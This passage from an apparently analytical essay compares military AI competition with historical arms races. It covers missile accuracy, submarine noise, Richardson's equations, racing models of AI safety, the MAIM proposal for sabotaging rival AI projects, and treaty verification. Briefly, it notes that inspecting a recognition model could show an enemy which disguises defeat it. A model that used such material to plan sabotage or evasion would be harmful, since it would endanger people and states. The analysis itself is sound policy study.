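Each German system lost value once the British knew how it worked, and the British countered each new one faster. Germany may have wasted Knickebein's best months by switching the beams on before it was ready for mass raids. An army with a new recognition model must also choose between using it early and saving it for an offensive. Countermeasures also have to be exact. At Coventry, the British knew that the beams existed, roughly where they pointed and how to jam them, but the jamming failed because they had one number wrong.

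### Missile accuracy

During the Cold War, the accuracy of nuclear missiles improved enormously while the missiles looked much the same from outside. Hafemeister (1983), in *Science and society test VIII*, gives the typical error of American missiles as about five miles in 1954 and a quarter of a mile in 1970. This matters little against a city. It matters a great deal against a silo, the underground concrete shaft that protects a missile. The US Senate heard testimony on this that used a simple formula:

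K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

Y is the warhead's explosive yield in megatons. CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius in nautical miles of the circle within which half of the warheads land. K measures how dangerous one warhead is to a hardened target such as a silo.

The formula compares two areas. Close to a nuclear explosion, the pressure is proportional to the warhead's power, Y, divided by the cube of the distance. The distance at which the blast can still crush a silo therefore grows with the cube root of Y, and the area within that distance grows with Y^(2/3). The area over which the warheads scatter grows with CEP^2. Halving the CEP makes K four times as large, while getting the same increase from a bigger explosion would take eight times the power, because 8^(2/3) = 4.

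A second formula turns K into the chance of destroying a silo that can withstand a pressure of H pounds per square inch:

P = 1 - e^(-K / (0.22·H^(2/3)))

The next table applies it to a 0.75-megaton warhead that always works, aimed at an American silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch.

| Error (CEP) | Chance of destroying the silo | Power needed for the same chance with an error of 280 metres |
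|---|---|---|
| 560 metres | 23% | 0.09 megatons |
| 280 metres | 65% | 0.75 megatons |
| 140 metres | 98.5% | 6 megatons |

Satellites could not detect this change. Hafemeister estimates that a satellite camera of that period could pick out objects about 15 centimetres across from a height of 150 kilometres. That was enough to count silos, and the counts reassured Americans who had feared a "missile gap". President Johnson said in 1967 that the space programme was worth its cost because "I know how many missiles the enemy has." But accuracy depends on gyroscopes, sensors and a mathematical model of the earth's gravity, all inside the missile.

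The United States learned from missile tests that Soviet guidance had become much more accurate. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) dates the start of these tests to autumn 1977. Simple calculations suggested that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy most of America's land-based missiles in a first strike. This "window of vulnerability" became the main argument for two new American missiles, the MX and the Trident II.

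Accuracy was especially worrying because one missile could by then carry several warheads, each with its own target. Suppose two sides have 100 missiles each, and two warheads together have a 72 percent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 at 50 silos destroys 36 missiles on average. It then has none left and its victim has 64, so the attack makes no sense. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker needs only 20 missiles to aim two warheads at each of the 100 silos. It destroys 72 missiles on average and still has 80, while the victim has 28.

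In both cases the two sides are exactly equal before the attack. Huntington expected innovation to keep rivals equal and that equality to prevent war, but in the second case an attack by either side ends the equality. A qualitative improvement had therefore given each side a reason to strike first, or to fear that the other would. This is the most serious evidence against his argument, even though no such attack took place.

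The danger was smaller than the simple calculations suggested. Bunn and Tsipis estimate that one warhead from the best Soviet missiles had a 63 percent chance of destroying an American silo, and two had an 86 percent chance. If a quarter of the missiles fail, the chance for two falls to the 72 percent used above. Unexpected winds or errors in the map of the earth's gravity could also push a whole group of warheads off target in the same direction, and the first explosions could destroy warheads arriving later. Bunn and Tsipis conclude that Soviet leaders could not have been reasonably confident of destroying much more than half of America's land-based missiles. Those missiles made up only a quarter of its strategic nuclear forces, and most of the rest were on submarines and bombers.

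Defenders could also respond by strengthening their silos instead of improving their own missiles. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that a moderately accurate missile that threatens a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch probably stops being a threat if the defender strengthens the silo to withstand 2,000. By the formula above, this would reduce the chance of destroying the silo from 70 percent to about 29 percent. That cancels nearly all the benefit of halving the missile's error, although the attacker can then halve the error again.

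A more recent American upgrade was even harder to see. *Burst Height Compensating Super Fuze* (Postol, 2017) describes a new fuze for warheads on submarine missiles. A warhead that would have landed too far beyond its target now explodes above it instead. According to Postol, this significantly raises the chance of destroying a hardened target, even though the missile is no more accurate. The new fuze is probably the closest nuclear equivalent to loading new model weights onto an old drone.

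Huntington wrote that in an arms race, "what is technically possible tends to become politically necessary", but *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1993), a history of missile guidance, argues that people could have stopped the technology's development. Missiles became more accurate because particular laboratories, armed services and politicians wanted accuracy and paid for it. The US Navy at first wanted submarine missiles mainly to threaten cities in retaliation, which takes much less precision than attacking silos. States also choose which AI models to improve, and a model that finds hidden missile launchers would frighten a nuclear rival far more than one that predicts when trucks will break down.

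### Quieter submarines

Navies find submerged submarines mainly by listening for them, so a quieter submarine is better even if it looks the same and carries the same weapons. For decades American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones. The gap narrowed from the late 1970s, and Americans blamed two leaks to the Soviet Union.

The first was the spy ring of John Walker, an American navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly 20 years with help from members of his family. The usual explanation is that decoded American messages showed Soviet commanders how easily the US Navy could follow their submarines. The National Interest's *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine* (2020) reports that the Victor III class was significantly quieter than earlier Soviet submarines and that some naval officers supposedly called it the Walker class. The nickname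 suggests that those officers credited Walker's spying, but Soviet engineers might have built a quieter submarine without it.

The second leak was a sale of machine tools. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four giant milling machines, disguised as drilling machines, for shaping submarine propellers. The Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls and told its government that the controls were for less sophisticated equipment. All four machines were working in Leningrad by late 1984. A more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise.

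*Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*, in the Christian Science Monitor, reports an American estimate that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over 15 to 20 years to make up for Toshiba's sale to the Soviet Union. In the Los Angeles Times (1987), Japan's trade minister recalls a congressman telling him that the US Navy would need 30 more submarines at $1 billion each. The sale was worth about $17 million, so on these figures each dollar the Soviet Union spent would cost the United States roughly $1,500 to $1,800.

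That ratio is meaningful only if the machines caused the improvement. Japanese experts pointed out that Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since about 1980, before the machines arrived. Toshiba also claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment, according to Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. A Norwegian inquiry later found that several Western companies had been selling the Soviet Union militarily useful technology for years. A State Department spokeswoman called this a "well-established pattern", according to Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

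Each side had a reason to favor its own account. American officials wanted stricter export controls, while Toshiba faced a ban on its products after a 92 to 5 Senate vote. The company did not deny that the sale had been illegal. According to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*, a report that Toshiba commissioned from a New York law firm described burned records and silenced whistle-blowers.

Machines that began operating in 1984 cannot explain why Soviet submarines were quieter in 1980, though they may have helped make later ones quieter. Outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from technology the Soviet Union had bought or stolen and how much came from its own engineers. The same problem affects the debate over how much Chinese models owe to distillation, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese developers would have built without it.

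### Where the comparison with models fails

Models differ most from these weapons in how quickly they can be copied. Huntington thought rivals would stay level partly because mass production takes so long that they learn of a new weapon before its owner has many of them. Britain learned of France's plan for ten more ironclads within months and had years to respond. An army that already has suitable drones can put a new model on all of them almost at once, so its rival may not learn of the model until the drones attack.

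Easy copying also helps rivals, who can steal a model file or train their own model on another's outputs. Copying and open releases have helped to keep the best open-weight models within about four to seven months of the best closed ones, much as Huntington would have predicted. His argument is therefore a better fit for commercial models that anyone can query than for a secret recognition model trained on footage that rivals don't have.

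AI models also change faster than earlier weapons did. Jennings called a race qualitative only if new weapons appeared every five years, whereas developers now replace their leading models within months. By Huntington's reasoning, this pace should make it very hard for either side to build a lasting advantage, and a leader that is slow to field its models can lose its advantage altogether. For models on the battlefield, the contest over radio beams in 1940 is a better guide than the competition in battleships, because in 1940 both sides adapted within weeks or months and neither had to build a new fleet.

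Private firms played a large part in both periods. Before 1914, arms makers spread new weapons by selling them abroad, whereas AI models now spread more through open releases and distillation. Huntington also expected small, specialised firms to matter most in a qualitative race. The Fourth Law, with its drone modules, fits that description quite well, but the companies that spend billions of dollars on frontier models do not. Investors and civilian customers pay for most of the work on those models, so taxpayers may hardly notice the competition. This fits Huntington's view that qualitative races put less strain on the public than quantitative ones.

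The last difference, that models have no common unit of strength, weakens the comparison most. According to Huntington, states in an arms race usually concentrate on the one weapon that both consider decisive, such as battleships before 1914, bombers in the 1930s and nuclear weapons after 1945. They can then express their aims as a ratio, and the weaker side can decide whether to accept it. With models, one state may be better at finding ships and the other at finding artillery, and there is no standard for weighing one lead against the other. A model that could break into any network might become the decisive weapon, but its value would fall as the other side repaired the flaws it used.

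Britain and France could settle at a three-to-two ratio of ships because each could count the other's fleet. The United States and China could have equally capable AI models today without either knowing it, and neither would then have the reassurance that Huntington expected equality to bring.

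## How uncertainty about a rival's models can raise the risk of war

A government that cannot tell how good its rival's models are has to guess, and it could lose a war if it guesses too low. If it prepares for the worst, its rival will see the preparations and may do the same, and both can end up with more weapons than either wanted.

This is a case of the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe (Jervis, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, 1978). A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbours less safe. But the large navy Britain needed before 1914 to protect its shipping could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever Britain intended. Two states that only want to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other.

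The dilemma is worst for states that could not recover from a surprise. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely fall behind for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. Governments now face a similar choice over AI. Waiting for better evidence about a rival is too dangerous if the best algorithm gives a decisive advantage, as Robert Work claimed, but they can wait if a good enough model will do, as Grossman and Goldman think.

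Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. These two variables produce four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Arms races are likely, and in a crisis each side has a reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but states can be secure with moderate forces |
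| Weapons differ visibly | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's weapons give warning | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone |

### Whether models favour attack

Jervis splits the first question in two. One part is how much a defender has to spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends, which mainly affects arms races. The other is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait, which mainly affects whether a crisis turns into a war.

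Models that find vehicles probably help the defender near the front, because defending troops can stay under cover while attackers have to drive across open ground in view of drones. The same models help an attacker when they run on long-range drones, because they make supply trucks and depots far behind the front easier to hit.

Models that find flaws in software give states a reason to strike first, because an attacker that waits may lose the use of a flaw when the defender patches it. This holds even if patching costs much less than searching for flaws. Defence could therefore have the advantage on the first part of Jervis's question, relative cost, while attack has it on the second, whether it is better to attack or defend with existing forces.

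The most dangerous models would be those that find hidden nuclear weapons. Jervis points out that missiles on submarines do not threaten each other, so each side can build more without forcing the other to respond. Equipment for finding submarines does threaten them. If a model could reliably pick out the sound of a submarine, its owner might hope to destroy the other side's missiles before they were launched, and the other side might fire early for fear of losing them. No public evidence shows that any model can detect submarines this reliably.

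Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage, and those beliefs can be wrong. Bismarck's short, successful wars convinced European governments that attack had the advantage. In 1914 they hurried to mobilise before their enemies did, but trenches and machine guns favoured defence. The war in Ukraine could similarly mislead governments that expect a war at sea to resemble it. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars speed up military competition in AI by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities, and that the effect on war between great powers depends partly on whether those capabilities favour attack.

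A stronger attack may not always leave states worse off, though. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A large defensive advantage was best for both, because each could deter the other with few arms. As the advantage shifted towards attack, the states' welfare first fell and then rose, so a small shift could do more harm than a larger one.

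### Whether anyone can tell attack from defence

Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued over whether offensive weapons could be told apart from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought the answer depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that some weapons clearly belonged in one category even if nobody could say exactly where the boundary was. A fort is the clearest example of a defensive one, because it cannot move into another country.

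Most models are harder than a fort to classify as offensive or defensive. A model that recognises tanks can steer a drone into an invading tank or a defending one. A model that only recognises Shahed attack drones in flight is more clearly defensive, but even air defences can support an attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without missiles that protected its troops from aircraft.

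Outsiders can learn something from the hardware, since a short-range interceptor threatens a neighbour less than a drone that flies hundreds of miles. But hardware gives less warning than it used to. Jervis expected states to have time to respond to an aggressor because building offensive weapons takes a while and is hard to hide. An army that already owns suitable drones can repurpose them by sending out new weights. Most military models therefore belong in the top row of the table, and their column depends on the task.

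Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones would not remove all suspicion either. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence has a large advantage, every state chooses defensive weapons, whether its aims are peaceful or not, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to prove its motives. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. States in Jervis's safest world may therefore still distrust each other, but they have less reason to act on that distrust.

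### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them as:

dx/dt = ky - ax + g

dy/dt = lx - by + h

Here x is the level of country A's arms, y is the level of country B's, and dx/dt is the speed at which A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms, and k is larger when A is more fearful. The term -ax is fatigue, the pressure to stop that comes from the burden of A's own arms. The term g is grievance, which makes A arm regardless of what B does. The constants l, b and h are B's equivalents of k, a and g.

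Suppose k and l are 0.5 and the other four constants are 1. If both countries have 2 units of arms, A's reaction adds 1, its grievance adds 1 and its fatigue removes 2, so A stays at 2 units, and so does B. If each country believes the other has 1 unit more than it has, they settle at 3 units, because each reacts to an imagined 4 units, which adds 2, while grievance adds 1 and fatigue removes 3.

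Arms levels settle only if ab > kl. Suppose A adds 1 unit. B eventually responds by adding l/b units, and A then adds k/a units for each of those, so A's first unit leads it to add another kl/(ab). If this ratio is less than 1, each round is smaller than the last and arms levels settle, but if it is more than 1, each round is larger. In the example, the ratio is 0.25.

A mistaken estimate matters more the closer a rivalry is to this limit. The table varies how strongly the two countries react and keeps the other constants at 1.

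| Reaction (k and l) | Arms with correct estimates | Arms if each overestimates the other by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 or more | Growth without limit | Growth without limit |

Jervis argued that when defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less than its rival did. In these equations, that corresponds to a low k.

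The equations also show that ignorance can lead to fewer arms. If both countries in the example underestimate each other by 1, they settle at 1 unit instead of 2. The effect depends on whether countries overestimate or underestimate their rivals. Officials probably tend to overestimate, because they expect more blame for a defeat than for an unnecessary weapon.

Fatigue may be unusually weak in a competition over models, since private investors pay for much of the work. If the fatigue coefficients a and b fall from 1 to 0.6 in the example, both sides settle at 10 units instead of 2. In Richardson's equations, a lighter burden leads both sides to build more arms, whereas Huntington thought the light burden of a race in quality made it safer.

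### Objections to the equations

It is unclear what x and y should measure. Smith notes that they could stand for spending, warheads, missile accuracy or even hostility. This makes the equations easy to apply and hard to disprove, because a researcher can keep changing the measure until one fits. Choosing a measure is even harder for AI models, which have no common unit of strength.

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914. Spending grew at an increasing rate, as the equations predict for an unstable arms race. But it would also have grown this way if arms makers and generals in each country had pushed it up regardless of the other side, or if both sides had been responding to a third. It is similarly uncertain whether the American and Chinese build-ups are responses to each other.

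Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence in military spending data of the stable reactions the equations describe. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

The equations also give neither country a budget or a strategy, and Richardson said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out the decision to go to war, so a runaway race could end in bankruptcy rather than war. With three countries, the race can be unstable even if each pair would be stable alone, which matters if the United States, China and Russia all watch one another. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017) found in *A critique of the Richardson equations* that adding random events to the equations changes the conditions under which they are stable.

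The equations are useful for working out what follows if governments react to each other, as the United States once did when it responded to Soviet missiles that did not exist. They cannot predict how many drones or models a state will have.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. American intelligence agencies had little idea how many such missiles would follow. Their U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the country. That December the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

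John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Soon after taking office, he sped up production of Polaris missiles for submarines and prepared to expand production of Minuteman missiles for silos.

By then better evidence was arriving. In August 1960 the United States recovered film from a Corona spy satellite for the first time, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the Soviet Union probably had about four.

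In Richardson's example, if only A overestimates its rival by 1, A settles at about 2.7 units and B at about 2.3, so A's mistake increases B's arms as well as its own. In the real case, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, although it had known since 1961 that it was far ahead. The mistaken estimate helped to start the build-up, but domestic politics and the air force's ambitions must have helped to keep it going.

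The correction also created a danger. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said in a speech that the United States was much stronger than the Soviet Union. A year later Khrushchev was installing missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the weakness the Americans had exposed.

### What could correct estimates of models

Satellites can show how many data centres a rival has and roughly how large they are, much as they once showed missile silos. Analysts can use this to estimate the most computing power the rival could be using for training. But they can't tell from the images whether the computers are training a model that finds ships or one that recommends films, or how well either model works.

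Other sources reveal more about some kinds of model. Anyone can test a commercial model by asking it questions, so the United States and China probably have a fair idea of each other's public language models. An army can examine a captured drone or watch a rival's equipment in another country's war. But rivals can observe almost nothing of a secret model that finds software flaws until its owner uses it. Estimates are therefore likely to be least accurate for the models that give the strongest reason to strike first.

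A state could also show its rival what its models can do. According to *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races*, states that are unsure of each other's strength and determination build weapons partly to reveal their own, which makes an arms race a costly way of sharing information. A battleship could serve this purpose because foreign officers could watch it without making it any weaker. But demonstrating a recognition model would help the rival work out how to deceive the model, and letting inspectors examine it would carry the same risk. States therefore have a reason to hide evidence that might deter or reassure a rival.

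### When knowing more adds to the danger

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached the opposite result in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a care level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone.

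Suppose two teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and both know that one leads in skill by 0.2. If the leader chose a care level above 0.2, its rival could win by taking hardly any care. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a lead of 0.8, the chance would be 20 percent.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster for two such teams, depending on what they know before they choose. Skill varies twice as much in the right-hand column, so it matters more relative to care.

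| What each team knows | Skill between 0 and 1 | Skill between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its own skill | 50% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own skill nor its rival's has to choose one level of care for every situation, and being careful is often worth the risk of losing. Once it knows how close the race is, it can take less care when the race is close. Most of the increase in danger in the table comes from a team learning its own skill. Learning the rival's skill adds to the danger only in the right-hand column.

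Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later changed this assumption so that a small lead raises the chance of winning by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. They found that teams stop cutting corners when they learn they are far apart, because the race is effectively decided, but cut more when they learn they are close. This second, harmful effect grows as the race becomes more decisive.

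Both models describe accidents caused by haste, and neither includes a war. They fit best where one side's carelessness would hurt both sides, for example if an AI early-warning system mistook a flock of birds for missiles. They fit less well where the careless side bears most of the harm, such as when an army skips testing an AI recognition system and then fails to spot the enemy's tanks.

Still, they are a reason to doubt that more information always calms a rivalry. Jervis thinks the 1950s would have been more dangerous if the leaders of both superpowers had understood how vulnerable the bombers and missiles they relied on were to a surprise attack, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first. A state that learns a feared rival is far behind should be less afraid and less hurried. If it learns that the rival is a few months behind, which is roughly where the best Chinese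 models stand, it might worry less about a surprise but hurry more.

### Striking before the rival catches up

A state that expects to lose its lead may prefer to attack while it still has one. Alfred von Tirpitz, who built up the German navy from 1898, feared such an attack. He expected his fleet to pass through a "danger zone", years when it would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to survive a British attack. In 1807 Britain had bombarded Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and taken the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. By his own account, Admiral Fisher suggested to King Edward VII doing the same to the German fleet. The king thought he was mad, and Britain outbuilt Germany instead.

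Huntington identified a second dangerous moment in an arms race, after the challenger has succeeded. The older power makes a late and frantic effort to regain its position, and the challenger has to decide whether to let it.

Britain could track the German fleet's growth by counting its ships. In a race over AI models, neither side can be sure when the danger zone begins or ends. A challenger might pass through it unnoticed, which would make an attack less likely. But the leader might also attack a project that was years from success, or one that had already succeeded and stored copies of its weights elsewhere.

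In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, proposed basing deterrence on this kind of threat. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. They expect that no great power would let a rival become the only one with such a system, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. A threatened power would spy on the rival's project, then sabotage it through covert cyberattacks, and if necessary bomb its data centres. They expect this prospect to deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argue that the great powers are already in it. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments tell each other what would trigger each step and build data centres away from cities.

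Unlike mutual assured destruction, in which states threaten to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on states threatening to attack a rival's AI project before it has harmed anyone, based on intelligence about its progress. Jason Ross Arnold argues that this creates an observability problem. Suppose a rival has 20 large training runs, one of them dangerous, and spies have an 80 percent chance of recognising the dangerous run but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, they would raise 0.8 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so if a state attacked after every alarm, about 70 percent of its attacks would hit harmless runs.

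Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two other critics, think mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. A cyberattack may only delay a project, and a state that fears one can spread its computers over many sites or put them underground. Its rival would then have to attack earlier, on weaker evidence. A state might also try to deter attacks on its data centres by threatening to retaliate with other weapons, which would bring back the risk of a larger war.

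One strong argument for the proposal is that if great powers would attack such a project, it is safer for everyone to know this in advance than to find out in a crisis. It is uncertain whether they would. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither China nor Iraq could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time, whereas both the United States and China can now.

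### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Data centres became targets in 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and that debris from a drone that had been shot down damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes caused outages across the region. About a month later, Iran warned that it considered American companies in the Gulf military targets, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as well as defence firms such as Boeing and Palantir. It also threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates. Iran did not carry out these threats.

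The strikes were deliberate, but Iran's motive is unclear. It may have wanted to hurt an American company, punish the Emirates for their ties with Washington, disrupt computing that it thought American forces were using, or hold back AI development in the Gulf. Clancy and Naugle offer no evidence to distinguish these motives. The later warning, in April, listed technology companies alongside arms makers, which fits the idea that Iran saw the technology companies as part of the American war effort. But because the warning came after the March attack, it is weak evidence of why Iran attacked.

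The strikes are not an example of MAIM, because the war had already begun and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop a particular model. The strikes do show that fairly cheap drones can disable expensive buildings, so the last step on Hendrycks's ladder is physically possible, at least against data centres that are within range and lack strong air defences. Destroying a data centre does less lasting damage than sinking a fleet if copies of the weights survive elsewhere, but the owner still loses computing power, which it needs to run its current model and train the next.

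Clancy and Naugle expect rivals to have less conspicuous options too. A state could attack a data centre's electricity or water supply, interfere with its chip deliveries, or spread propaganda among local people who already oppose it. These options come from a cause-and-effect diagram that contains no estimates, so it doesn't show how likely any of them is. A victim might not be able to tell such an attack from a power cut or an ordinary protest, which would make it less likely to retaliate after a real attack but more likely to accuse a rival falsely.

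### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson noted that historians had mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929. Most wars evidently start without one. An arms race could still make war more likely, and political scientists have tried to measure this since the 1970s.

In 1979 Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the two sides' rates of arms growth beforehand, so the resulting index was high only if both had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

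Paul Diehl tried to repeat the study in 1983 with different rules and found almost no pattern. The results differed partly because the two men counted wars differently. The First World War can be counted as one war or as a separate war for each pair of countries that fought in it. Counting by pairs also counts the arms race before 1914 many times, so it dominates the result.

| Study | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
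|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

Diehl's own figures still slightly support Wallace's conclusion, but with only 12 arms races the difference could easily be due to chance. If one more of those disputes had become a war, the share that did so would have risen from 25 to 33 percent.

Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reconciled the two sides by testing several measures of an arms race on several lists of disputes. In every combination, disputes were more likely to become wars if the countries had been arming, and removing the contested pairs of countries from the world wars made little difference. This is good evidence that the association is real, though probably much weaker than Wallace thought.

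A correlation between arms races and wars does not show that arms races cause wars. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that the link could be direct, indirect or spurious. For example, two countries that quarrel over a province for decades are likely both to arm and to fight, and the quarrel could cause both. Sample later separated long-standing rivals from other countries and found that build-ups made war more likely in both groups. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl reached a different conclusion in 2011, and the question remains open. Sample's later results also suggest that nuclear weapons may weaken the connection, which would matter a great deal for the United States and China.

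The length of an arms race is no better a guide to whether it will end in war. In Huntington's list, the races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average and those that petered out lasted about 20. This might mean that the danger fades with time, but the same pattern would appear if the risk were constant from year to year, because war cuts a race short.

According to deterrence theory, arming should prevent wars by raising the losses an attacker can expect. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending improve deterrence only modestly. If arming does little to prevent war and may sometimes help cause it, a government risks less by holding back than the theory implies.

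These studies provide little direct evidence about models, because they identify arms races by fast growth in military spending or forces. If two countries went to war after years of competing over models, a researcher using Wallace's method might well record no arms race before the war.

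## Whether limits on military models can be agreed and checked

Arms treaties have mostly limited things that other states could count or measure. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship of either type could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships, and the battleship race stopped for more than a decade.

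The rivalry moved to ships that the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not cap the number of cruisers, so navies built many of about that size. It also provided for no inspections, and observers could not determine a ship's weight by looking at it from shore. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar after an explosion on board, and British officials examined it and found that it was over the 10,000-ton limit.

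A treaty that limited only the number of drones would leave both sides free to improve the models inside them. The SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, signed in 1972, had a similar gap. It froze the number of silos and submarine tubes from which the United States and the Soviet Union could launch long-range missiles. Each side checked the other by satellite, and both promised not to hide launchers. But the agreement did not limit the missiles' accuracy, which was improving quickly, or the number of warheads on each missile. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States put three warheads each on 550 Minuteman missiles, which added 1,100 warheads without any new silos.

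START I, signed in 1991, went further by limiting the total payload that each side's missiles could carry, as well as launchers and warheads. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Under START I, both sides had to send telemetry unencrypted, with narrow exceptions, and then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Analysts could use this to work out how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. So rivals have agreed to share performance data about their most important weapons. The last treaty in this line, New START, expired in February 2026, and Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that no agreed successor involves China.

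### When inspection helps an attacker

Arming is expensive, so two rivals could often be just as safe with fewer weapons on both sides, but they seldom agree to this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because a state has to reveal enough to prove that it is complying, and what it reveals may help its rival to attack. Some facts are safer to reveal than others. For example, knowing how much a missile can carry does not help anyone shoot it down. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can prove compliance without exposing too much.

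Iraq in the 1990s shows why a government might have reason to obstruct inspectors even if it has nothing illegal left to hide. After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent teams to search for banned weapons, and American intelligence used the inspections to learn about the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed sites belonging to some of those services.

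Suppose an agreement saves each side 10 units, and inspectors catch a violation with probability p. A cheater gains 20 units if undetected and loses 20 if caught, so cheating has no expected gain once p reaches 0.5. Inspection also exposes secrets, and the inspected state loses c·p units as a result. It will accept inspection only if c·p is less than 10. If c is 12, any p between 0.5 and 0.83 satisfies both conditions. If c is 30, the state will accept inspection only if p is below about 0.33, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

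Inspecting a military model would probably reveal a lot that an enemy could use against it. An inspector who receives a recognition model's weights, or is only allowed to test it on pictures, can search for disguises that defeat it. If Russia had access to Ukraine's dataset, it could learn which vehicles, seasons and parts of the front Ukraine has filmed, and so which ones Ukraine's models were not trained on. A full report on a robustness test is even more useful to an enemy, because it lists the disguises that work.

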